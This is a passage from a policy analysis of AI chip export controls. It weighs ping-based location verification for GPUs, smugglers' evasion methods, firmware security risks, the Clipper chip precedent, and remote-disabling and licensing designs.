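Nvidia has since built its own version. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters story, reported in December 2025 that customers would be able to install software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to publish the code for outside researchers to inspect. The resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 30 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told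 Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster says the company told him in private that it could do what the Chip Security Act requires.

A deployment on 100,000 chips is good evidence that the software can run in working data centres. It is weaker evidence about smugglers, because the tool has been optional and a customer with something to hide had no reason to install it. The associations were also considering tens of millions of chips and servers, far more than this deployment covered. Nvidia says that the signed reports are available only on its two most recent generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, though the H100 prototype suggests that older hardware can support at least a simple version.

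The estimated cost of the basic system is small. Avellar and Grunewald, like CSIS, put it at under $1 million for firmware and at most $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS's 2024 paper gave a lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years.

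IAPS thinks several servers would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, because these regions are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, one server might cover only a single city and its surroundings, so the areas where smuggling is most likely are among the more expensive to cover.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, though such a gap can have innocent causes. Two years of the most expensive server network would cost $25 million, less than 1% of the gap. But the estimates for firmware and servers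 leave out the cost of investigating suspicious results and the time data-centre staff would spend keeping the system connected.

### How pings compare with inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, gives the fullest answer to the claim that location checks would not work. It assesses whether five categories of method are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The categories are physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, methods based on network connections, and pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The others fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

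Avellar and Grunewald rated many of the same methods for effectiveness, and their ratings mostly agree with CSET's findings.

| Method | Main weakness | Meets CSET's four criteria | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Slow and labour-intensive; the owner may stage equipment | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspection, in which the owner sends in a chip on request | The owner may send a replica or alter its serial number | No | High |
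| Video inspection | Staged or AI-generated footage | No | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | Inadequate security | No | Not rated |
| GPS | Signals are easy to imitate and weak indoors | No | Not rated |
| Methods based on network connections | Insecure underlying networks | No | Not rated |
| Pings | Low precision; the chip must be installed and connected | Yes | High |

The clearest disagreement is over mail-in inspections. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. They argue that this would disrupt data centres very little. In one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, staff already replaced about 0.45% each year because of faults. But the officials receiving the chips would need secure storage and enough training to recognize replicas. A deadline of a day or two also narrows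 down a chip's location far less than a timed signal does. CSET's doubts about security seem justified unless officials also test the chip's key.

Physical inspection is less reliable than its reputation suggests. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants replaced servers already shipped to China with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Replicas like these would have failed a cryptographic check, which requires the chip to sign a random number. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment is running, and suggest confirming a sample of serial numbers by attestation.

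CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what physical inspections and pings would cost in each and how many diverted chips each method would probably find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. With so many scenarios, the result is unlikely to depend on one favourable guess about, say, the amount of smuggling. However, all the scenarios come from the same model, so a mistaken assumption in it could affect every one. The result also only ranks the two methods, and pings could beat inspections in every scenario but still miss most smuggled chips in some of them.

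CSET's overall judgement is more guarded than the proponents' early estimates. It concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also says the shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. This supports the critics' demand for caution but undercuts the SIA's description of the technology as "potentially infeasible".

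### Smuggled chips that never reply

A smuggler who knows about the check can simply keep the chip offline, so diverted chips will rarely send replies showing that they are in China. Much of the system's value therefore depends on what officials do about chips that do not reply.

Chips can miss a location check for many innocent reasons, such as repairs or an owner deliberately keeping a data centre offline. In a hypothetical example, smugglers have diverted 20,000 of one million exported chips and keep them all offline. If 10% of the other 980,000 also miss a check, 118,000 chips are silent, and only about one in six of those is smuggled. If repeated checks over several weeks cut the share of legitimate chips that stay silent to 1%, about 29,800 silent chips remain, and about two thirds of them are smuggled. Persistent silence is therefore much better evidence of smuggling than an occasional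 missed check.

Officials would learn more by looking at groups of chips, and IAPS expects regulators to monitor together those that share a buyer or a shipping company. If a reseller's customer bought 5,000 chips and 4,800 have never replied to a ping, that justifies a visit, even if there could be an innocent reason for any one chip's failure to reply. BIS can use these patterns to decide where to send its few inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald similarly recommend video or physical inspections when a ping-based check finds something odd.

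The March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would have required reports of chips that stopped responding, which would have produced many false alarms but kept the most useful evidence of smuggling. The June version lets the Secretary of Commerce decide not to require these reports. If the Secretary did so, a smuggler could defeat much of the system by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

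Avellar and Grunewald warn that delay-based checks cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage, because they begin only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. A register with a deadline for each chip's first reply to a ping could alert officials to a missing chip, but perhaps only months after it had reached China.

### Evasion by capable smugglers

Some adversaries could make a chip in China pass the check by interfering with the timing, copying the chip's secret key or taking control of landmark servers. These attacks all require more skill than keeping a chip offline, but none is purely theoretical. IAPS concedes that delay-based methods will not always be reliable against determined adversaries.

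Key theft is especially important because it would undermine even the strict physical limit. The timing shows that whoever holds the key is nearby, which is evidence about the chip only if the key has never left it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead, and their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Telling apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model is much harder, so the method is a promising addition to keys but not yet a replacement for them.

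Other defences address interference with timing. If replies must arrive within a fixed time, a smuggler cannot pass by adding delay. Landmark servers close to the approved site make it harder to imitate a nearby chip, and with a register, the smuggler must imitate one particular place rather than anywhere outside China. The design document proposes calculations that remain accurate if an adversary controls some of the servers. These measures cost more as the network becomes denser, and servers close to an adversary's territory are easier to attack.

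The academic research behind location verification is less reassuring about smuggling than its age might suggest. IAPS notes that many earlier designs were meant to check on cloud companies that might quietly move a customer's data to a cheaper country. Such a company has a reputation to protect and little reason to spend heavily on deception, while a smuggling network with government support has more money and less to fear from discovery. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls the main approaches mature, but for the same reason, this is better evidence that they can track ordinary shipments than that they can catch smuggling backed by a state.

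Proponents answer that a check can be useful even if it can be evaded. IAPS compares it to an email spam filter, which stops crude attempts and misses some sophisticated ones. Even a well-funded smuggler would have to build and maintain a system of deception, and one mistake might expose it. The comparison is fair for small smugglers. Some of the Chinese purchases that Kondi traced involved only a few dozen chips, and buyers on that scale probably could not afford an elaborate technical attack.

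Large smuggling networks are the best able to evade the check, because much of the cost of a deception system probably does not depend on the number of chips, and a network that moves tens of thousands of them could spread that cost thinly. But they also have the most chips to account for, and so the most chances to make a mistake. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the main aim of enforcement is to detect and disrupt these large networks, since stopping all smuggling is impossible. Feldgoise also says added costs could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much.

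### Chips used from abroad

The associations and Hoefer are right that even perfect location data would miss a Chinese company that rents computing power in, say, Malaysia. Voltgrid News lists this among the limits of ping-based verification, and the design document states that cloud access is outside its scope.

This objection would be decisive only if physical smuggling were a minor problem, and the evidence suggests it is not. The gap in the trade figures for Malaysia and the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips both concern hardware that seems to have crossed into China. Location checks might push some buyers of smuggled chips towards renting chips abroad, which would reduce the benefit of the checks. But renters depend on a cloud company that American or local authorities can question, while chips in China are largely out of those authorities' reach. Avellar and Grunewald propose separate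 measures for rented chips, including closer checks on customers and audits of how much computing power a cloud company supplies to each one.

### A trial period and an independent operator

CSET recommends that any requirement initially let each responsible company choose its method, and Feldgoise says that BIS should accept any method that meets the four criteria. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that had worked best or continue to let companies choose. The June 2026 amendment would be more permissive, since it would also accept periodic statements from American companies that keep control of their chips.

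The trade associations also want testing, but they asked Congress to wait for a NIST feasibility review before legislating. Under CSET's plan, companies would do the testing while already subject to a requirement. Waiting would protect companies from paying for a method that fails, but a requirement would give them a reason to make one work, which a voluntary review would not. Letting companies use inspections in the meantime limits the risk of CSET's approach. CSET has the better case as long as the trial includes people actively trying to fool the system, because Nvidia's deployment has not resolved the associations' objection about how the method would perform against an opponent.

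Someone must also keep track of each chip as it changes hands. CSET would make a single body (such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is elsewhere. Otherwise, a chip could pass through several resellers, and each might assume that another was responsible for it.

Proponents disagree about who should run the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD run the landmark network, with exporters or users starting a check when BIS asked for one. This would be quick to set up, as Nvidia already has servers that do something similar. CSET would prefer a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chipmaker running the checks would be looking for evidence that its own chips had ended up in China, and each case it found could lose it a customer or prompt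 an investigation. An independent operator would not have that reason to overlook suspicious patterns, but customers would have to trust one more organization with the record of where their chips are.

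## Whether a location check makes a chip less secure

An independent operator may have no reason to overlook smuggling, but hackers could still break into its servers. The vulnerability argument is that any built-in control gives outsiders a way to reach the chip, and an attacker will eventually use it. A location check has several components, and what an attacker could do depends on which one is compromised.

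### Exposed data, stopped chips and altered results

An attacker could harm a chip's owner by exposing data, stopping the chip or altering its results. The exposed data might be an AI model, a customer's files or only the chip's location. Altered results could be the hardest harm to notice, because the chip would keep running while the model on it gave wrong answers. In an essay for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, O'Grady warns of both leaked locations and shutdowns, but each needs its own evidence, because a leak of location data does not show that anyone could stop a chip.

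AI chips already have security flaws. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, describes University of Toronto research showing that flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory could cut a machine-learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, describes research in which a hardware attack made chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers. Neither report involves a location check, so the question is how much a check would add to the existing risk. Chipmakers have strong commercial reasons to protect a chip's memory, yet researchers found a serious flaw in it, so new code for a location check could well have flaws too.

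### What an attacker could do with each component

A delay-based check relies on five components.

| Component | What an attacker who controlled it could do | Possible harm to the customer | Does it already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Make another machine pose as the chip | Exposed data, if the customer sends work to the impostor | Yes, in recent chips |
| Firmware and software that answer the check | Anything that code has permission to do | Exposed data, stopped chips or altered results | Partly |
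| Network path | See when the chip replies, or block its replies | Exposed activity; a false alarm | Yes, except in isolated data centres |
| Landmark server | Fake the timings and record the chips' network addresses | Exposed location | Nvidia runs similar servers |
| Central registry | Look up where chips are and who owns them | Exposed location and ownership | Only in scattered records |

Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, already uses much of this. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a software agent on each server, and the agent obtains measurements from the GPU, signed using certificates stored on the chip. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips that support this attestation, a location check could probably use the existing keys.

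A stolen device key would not by itself let anyone read the chip's memory, stop the chip or change its results. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the main danger is that another chip could impersonate the real one, which would deceive the regulator rather than harm the owner. But cloud customers also use attestation to confirm that they are sending confidential work to a genuine chip, and a chip using a stolen key might receive that work. This risk already exists, but a location check could increase it by giving smugglers a new reason to learn how to extract keys. The same paper judges that existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable state attackers. Designers could give the location check its own key, though a technique that extracted one key might also extract the other.

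One defence the paper describes is a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and a secure processor, which could make the chip self-destruct if someone tried to extract the key. But a fault in the enclosure, or an attacker who knew how to trigger the self-destruction, could then disable an honest customer's chip. An ordinary timed check doesn't carry this risk because it has no self-destruct mechanism.

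The most serious concern is the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip beneath the customer's own programs. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers issue a firmware update that gives each chip a secret key and a "limited interface" between the check and the rest of the chip. If the interface worked as intended, the new code could sign a random number but could not read an AI model. But if the code mishandled a malformed message, an attacker might get past the interface and gain the firmware's privileges, which could be enough to cause all three harms.

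The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the check would use secure channels that Nvidia already operates, and would run separately from the customer's work, much as temperature monitoring does. It concludes that a software update would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". That may be true, but it does not rule out new software vulnerabilities, which should worry the critics most.

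Much of the code can stay outside the firmware. Nvidia's agent runs on the server's ordinary processor and, according to Nvidia's *Architecture*, a technical guide, reads the state of the server's processor, memory, disk and network. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning that it does not change the server's configuration, but this description does not cover what an attacker who took it over could do. Elsewhere in its documentation, Nvidia tells staff to enrol the agent using administrator rights. If the agent keeps those rights while it runs, a flaw in it could expose or disrupt the whole server.

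The network path and the landmark servers are less dangerous. An eavesdropper would learn that a chip was online but not what it was computing. Blocking the replies would make the chip look missing and might prompt an inspection, but the chip would keep running. An attacker who controlled a landmark server could deceive the regulator by faking the timings. To harm the customer, the attacker would also need a flaw in the software that receives the server's messages.

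Landmark servers affect how much location data there is to steal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that delay-based measurements are typically very imprecise but can be very precise if the server is very close to the chip. A dense network of servers is the best way to catch capable smugglers, but it would also reveal more about honest customers' locations.

### The Clipper chip

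Nvidia and O'Grady both cite the Clipper chip as proof that built-in controls fail. In 1992 AT&T announced a device to encrypt telephone calls. According to Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, American officials worried that criminals would use it to evade wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The government announced the chip in April 1993.

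Each call had its own 80-bit key, called the session key. Before two Clipper chips could talk, they exchanged a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which had three parts:

- the chip's 32-bit serial number;
- a copy of the session key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip;
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was valid.

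The chip encrypted the whole field with a key that all Clipper chips shared. Two federal agencies each kept half of every chip's unique key so that the government could access the content of calls. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves, combine them to recover the session key, and listen to the call.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card that used the same scheme. In Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, he showed that a user could replace the field with random digits. The receiving chip could check only the 16-bit checksum, so one random field in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, would pass. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds:

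65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

With 60 cards working in parallel, the search would take less than 45 seconds. The two users could then communicate using the cipher at full strength, while a government wiretapper who opened the field would find meaningless digits.

The flaw therefore let users escape surveillance without letting outsiders listen to them. Blaze wrote that his methods exposed no encrypted traffic and did not weaken the system for the people communicating. NIST (1994), which was defending the system, agreed. It added that the designers had known about the weakness and that manufacturers had accepted a checksum only if the whole field stayed within 128 bits.

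O'Grady writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", which is the opposite of what Blaze found. Nvidia writes that the flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the software. This is closer to Blaze's finding, since users could modify their own software to avoid wiretaps, but the harm was to the government's access.

Clipper does support the critics in another way, because its database of users' keys was the kind of single point of failure Nvidia warns about. In 2011, Blaze called the growing database a "very attractive target" for eavesdroppers. A thief who obtained the keys could have decrypted calls from many people who had done nothing wrong.

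The Clipper chip relied on a government database of secret keys. A timed location check does not need one, because a landmark server can check a chip's signature with a public key, which cannot produce new signatures or decrypt anything. An attacker who stole every public key on the server would gain no power over the chips. As long as the signing keys never leave the chips, the comparison with Clipper does not hold for the most serious harm, the exposure of content.

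Blaze's discovery is more relevant to whether a location check would catch smugglers than to whether it makes a chip less secure. In both systems, the person the control is meant to constrain physically holds the device. However, a modern digital signature is far too long to guess, so a smuggler would have to steal a key or interfere with the timing.

Blaze also considered making Clipper devices self-destruct after receiving too many invalid fields. He rejected the idea because an attacker could disable an honest user's device by sending it noise. The same danger would arise if a chip automatically slowed down or stopped after missing a location check, but not if the system only reported the missed check to a person.

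### Government access and the wiretap intrusion

Blaze was also one of the fifteen computer scientists and security specialists who wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argued that if governments required companies to guarantee law enforcement access to all data and communications, companies would have to abandon good security practices, such as deleting keys immediately after use. The requirement would also make systems more complex, and so more likely to contain flaws. It would create a concentrated target for attackers, because someone would have to keep the means of unlocking the data.

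A location check shares only some of these problems. The warning about complexity applies because the check adds code and connections, though far fewer than a system for unlocking every kind of data. The warning about concentrated targets applies to the registry. The check does not give anyone access to content, or require a company to keep old encryption keys or weaken its encryption. *Keys Under Doormats* is therefore good evidence against building access to customers' work into a chip, including the "workload verification" that Flynn of the trade group ITI fears, but weaker evidence against a location check that times a signature.

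The intrusion into American telephone networks revealed in autumn 2024 shows that these dangers are real. American law requires telephone companies to build in a way to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, broke into several of these companies. According to TechRadar's *FBI confirms Chinese hackers accessed US government official devices, networks*, the hackers obtained customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people in government, and also got into a system that handles wiretap requests. A joint statement by the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, quoted by TechTarget, confirms that the stolen material included information subject to court-ordered requests.

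Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that, according to a senior FBI official, the wiretap systems were only one of several targets and the group had "much broader" aims. These accounts do not establish that the private communications came from the wiretap systems. The link is clearer in an earlier breach, which Senator Ron Wyden describes in a letter about the 2024 intrusion. He cites reports that attackers used the interception system of Greece's largest telephone company in 2004 to spy on the prime minister and senior defence and foreign ministry officials. Because the system was built to intercept calls, anyone who controlled it could intercept them.

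An attacker who controlled a landmark server would have no comparable access, because the server never receives the customer's data. But even a list of wiretap targets was valuable to the hackers. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), in a letter to Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, quotes an intelligence official who said the breach could show China exactly whom the American government was interested in. A registry of AI chips would show where governments and leading companies keep their computing power, even if it contained nothing about what the chips do. The wiretap case is better evidence for this harm than for the other possible harms of a location system.

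### Remaining objections and possible safeguards

Proponents have not fully answered the objection about firmware. The more a check has to resist a dishonest owner, the deeper designers must build it into the chip, where a flaw could do more damage. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests a method that runs as ordinary software and does not use the chipmaker's keys. It identifies a GPU by its physical characteristics and combines this fingerprint with timed messages. The method located one B200, a Blackwell chip, to within 79 km, and an older V100, which was further from the nearest reliable landmark, to within 298 km. However, it gives weaker guarantees than a cryptographic key, and the paper presents it mainly as a check on cooperative operators. It would be a poor choice for checking a reseller that BIS already suspects, though it might suit customers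 who are willing to prove where their chips are but do not want new firmware.

For checks that do need firmware, the best safeguard is to publish the specification and let outsiders attack the system. The government kept Clipper's cipher secret and let only a small panel of civilian experts examine it, yet Blaze found a basic weakness once he had a prototype. Nvidia has published its agent's code. A rule could require the same for any firmware that answers location checks. It could also require this firmware to accept only one kind of message, of a fixed length, because a short program that does one thing is easier to inspect than a general monitoring tool.

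The objection about isolated data centres is strong, but it applies only to location checks that need a network connection. Requiring an isolated site to open a connection would remove one of its main protections. Avellar and Grunewald propose letting customers start the checks themselves, which could limit the danger because a data centre could open an outgoing connection briefly and stay closed to unexpected messages. Even that would be unacceptable at a truly isolated site. Nvidia's agent can save its results to a local file, which could help an auditor identify the chips, but a file cannot provide the live timing that shows where a chip is. Such sites need the inspections or company statements that the June 2026 amendment allows for. The objection would be decisive if the Secretary of Commerce required pings everywhere.

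The risk from a registry would remain even if all the software worked perfectly. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS already has the quantities and buyers listed in export licences and filings, and that certain approved data centres must keep inventories and report twice a year. But these records are scattered, and the licences and filings show what companies shipped over time rather than where each chip is now. A single, current database would be much more useful to both BIS and a foreign intelligence service. The June amendment leaves out chips inside the United States, so the database need not cover domestic laboratories or military sites, but it could still reveal allied governments' computing sites.

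The operator could reduce this risk by collecting less data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that contacts the landmark server itself, possibly without giving its identity, and works out its own location. It then proves only that it is in an allowed area. This design protects honest customers well, but the regulator must be able to trust the device to measure and report correctly, and the paper's version needs stronger physical protection than current chips have. More simply, the operator could delete the timing records of chips that pass and keep only the result. BIS would still need a list of the chips that should reply in order to notice missing ones, but it could keep serial numbers apart from site addresses and combine them only when a chip fails a check.

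The third-party operator that CSET recommends would help with security if it could not change the chips. Chipmakers write the firmware and distribute its updates, so an attacker who took over that process could do far more damage than one who controlled a landmark server. If separate organizations handled the two jobs, a breach at the operator would expose location data but would not let the attacker install software. But hackers would also have one more organization to attack.

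The complaint about deadlines is weaker now that the bill allows a year instead of 180 days. The March 2026 text, as Rehman quotes it, also called only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. A year may be enough for chips that already support attestation, but it is short for older chips that need new firmware, because a chipmaker would have to write the code, let outsiders test it and fix the flaws they find. Shao (2026), a law-journal critique of the bill, calls its language ambiguous and recommends technical changes that would also guard against cybersecurity risks. The Secretary could avoid much of the deadline problem by starting with Blackwell and newer chips and accepting inspections for the rest.

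### A test of a deployed system

An independent security review could settle much of the dispute about firmware and network connections. Fleet Intelligence is the obvious system to review because it is already widely used. Nvidia called it "a secure tool" in its announcement of 30 November 2026. CSET compared methods and judged that ping-based checks in general can meet its security standard, but such a comparison cannot reveal a programming error in a particular product.

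The reviewers should begin with the access critics fear an attacker might gain, including full control of the servers that communicate with the chips. They would then try to read a customer's data, stop a GPU and change the output of a model running on it. A second team would have physical possession of some chips and try to extract their keys. The review should cover the firmware and Nvidia's own servers as well as the published agent, and the chipmaker should not be able to suppress the results.

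If the reviewers controlled the servers and still obtained only signed replies and approximate locations, the vulnerability argument would be weak against that version of the system. If they could reach customers' data or interrupt the chips, the critics would be right about that design, and BIS should not require it until the chipmaker had fixed the flaw and the reviewers had repeated their test. Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a location check needs, so a flaw in its monitoring functions would not show that a simpler tool was insecure. Each major update would need a new review because it could introduce vulnerabilities.

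## Remote disabling and the risk of government abuse

An attacker who breaks into a well-designed location system can learn where chips are, but would need another software flaw to stop them. A remote-disabling system is built to stop chips, so a single stolen key, faulty update or government order could halt many machines at once. Better security makes key theft less likely and testing catches many faulty updates, but neither prevents a government from misusing a system that works as intended.

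The main designs for remote disabling are a direct off command, offline licensing and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They differ in who holds the keys and what a chip does when no message arrives.

### A direct off command

The simplest design resembles the remote lock on a stolen phone:

1. The operator selects the chips to stop by their identity numbers.
2. The operator signs an "off" command with a secret key and sends it over the internet.
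3. Each chip checks the signature and stops.

The chipmaker would probably hold the key that authorises a disabling command, since it already signs the chips' firmware, but a government could order the company to use it. A chip that is offline never receives the command and keeps running, so a network outage wouldn't disable honest owners' chips, but a smuggler could evade the command by unplugging a cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that there is no reliable way to send an off signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places. A direct command would work best against law-abiding customers, whose data centres are online and easy to find.

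An owner could contest a decision to disable the chips only after they had stopped, unless the law required advance notice. Anyone who stole the operator's key could do everything the operator could. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure fits this design better than any other.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it has current permission to run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module that ties the chip to a licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically, much as a software company renews a product licence. CNAS mainly intends this to stop chips whose owners acquired them in breach of an export agreement or refuse a check that the law requires.

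Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, works out a version for existing chips:

1. The owner sends the regulator each chip's identity number, along with any information the regulator demands about the owner, the location or the intended use.
2. The regulator signs a small file that names the chip, gives the licence a number and sets an allowance. The example in the paper allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.
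3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, confirms that the licence is new and records it as used.
4. The chip counts down as it runs. At zero it halts, unless another licence is ready.

Staff can carry the file into the building by hand, so the design suits even an isolated data centre.

A firmware lock alone might not stop a smuggler with a good hardware laboratory. Petrie's 2025 paper therefore proposes spreading the lock across thousands of tiny circuits, each of which controls a small but essential function and requires its own licence. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker, who usually needs to find only one weakness, would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them.

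The regulator holds the private key, and in the main versions of both designs the chip needs only the public key to check a licence. A thief who stole the private key could issue unlimited licences to smugglers but could not use it to switch chips off. For honest owners, the greater danger is that someone destroys the key or declines to use it. Petrie (2025) warns that losing every copy would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. The chipmaker's firmware-signing key is dangerous under any design, because malicious firmware signed with it could stop a chip directly.

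Neither paper explains how an owner could appeal. Petrie leaves open who should decide on licences, but says it should probably not be chipmakers, because they might hesitate to refuse a customer. Existing American law would offer owners little help, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most of the federal law that companies use to challenge an agency's decisions in court, though constitutional claims remain possible. A workable scheme would need its own rules for notifying owners, giving reasons and hearing appeals.

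### How an outage would stop licensed chips

Suppose every licence lasts 30 days and the fleet's renewal dates are evenly spread. If each chip renews its licence after 15 days, it always has at least 15 days left when an outage begins, so an outage shorter than that stops no chips. If each chip renews only when its licence expires, an outage stops about 3.3% of the fleet per day.

| Length of outage | Share stopped if chips renew at day 15 | Share stopped if chips renew only on expiry |
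|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 3.3% |
| 7 days | 0% | 23% |
| 15 days | 0% | 50% |
| 20 days | 33% | 67% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |

Early renewal delays the losses, but after day 15 they come twice as fast, at about 6.7% of the fleet per day. The losses are gradual only if expiry dates are evenly spread. If a company switches on a new data centre in a single day, every licence there might expire together.

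These figures assume that the chips stay powered. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, and in the 2025 design its allowance resets to zero. A power cut during a network outage could therefore stop chips long before their licences were due to expire. The 2024 design lets owners store spare licences in case this happens. Spares are harder to keep in the 2025 design because it ties each licence to a random number the circuit has just generated.

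The same table shows that, with renewal at day 15, a regulator that deliberately stopped renewing licences would wait between 15 and 30 days for the chips to stop. That is slow in an emergency, but it gives an owner time to go to court. Petrie wants regulators to be able to halt chips in an emergency, and suggests making owners prove that they have used their old licences before they get new ones. That would prevent stockpiling, but it would also remove the reserve that protects an owner from an outage or an unjust refusal. Longer licences give owners more protection but make an emergency halt slower.

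### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious design for international agreements. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which controls everything that enters or leaves the chip. The design would work as follows:

1. A group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, agrees on a rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run.
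2. The approvers sign firmware that contains the rule.
3. The owner installs the firmware, and the second processor checks the signatures.
4. The second processor enforces the rule inside the enclosure, without reporting the chip's work to anyone.
5. The firmware expires after a set period, perhaps three months, and the owner needs a new version.

Each approver holds its own key. A network failure is a minor problem, because the chip can run for months without a connection and staff can bring in updates by hand. A diplomatic failure is more dangerous, because the current version expires if the approvers cannot agree on the next one, and every chip could then lock down at once.

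*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests requiring every approver's signature for a new rule but fewer, perhaps only one, to extend the old firmware. No single approver could then threaten to shut down the whole system by refusing to sign. But a state could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old firmware for its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions makes this harder, but with three approvers, two could threaten to shut down the third's chips.

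This design also gives owners no direct right of appeal. They are protected because at least one approver would probably object to an abusive rule, but that helps little if the owner's country has no seat among the approvers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a seat.

The design is also unfinished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues were confident that some variant was feasible but not yet sure how secure it could be.

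### How many signatures a licence should need

Sharing the keys among several parties seems to protect against both thieves and abusive governments. In a licensing system, however, the two protections conflict. If there are *n* possible signers and a licence needs *k* signatures, a thief must steal *k* keys to forge one, and *n* − *k* + 1 signers can stop a chip by refusing. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With five signers:

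| Signatures a licence needs | Keys a thief must steal to forge one | Refusals that stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Petrie's 2024 paper suggests guarding against a leaked key by having several regulators, perhaps two thirds of them, sign each licence. Aarne and Petrie are concerned with abuse, and suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running, so all of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped.

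The second arrangement suits a treaty better than it suits export controls. If China were one of the signers, it could license every chip smuggled into the country. Making the United States the only signer would keep the licences effective against China but leave allies with no protection from Washington. A compromise would be to let any one of a group of allies sign. CNAS names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as countries with important positions in the chip supply chain. If each of them could issue a licence, Washington alone could not shut down an ally's data centre, but smugglers could get licences if any member failed to enforce the controls.

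### Tractors, lithography machines and the CrowdStrike outage

Manufacturers already keep some control over machines they have sold. In the best-known case, according to a May 2022 CNN report, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine. The machines included tractors, combine harvesters and seeders. Some were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that they had been locked remotely. CNN relied on an unnamed local contact, and it is unclear whether the dealer or the manufacturer sent the lock command.

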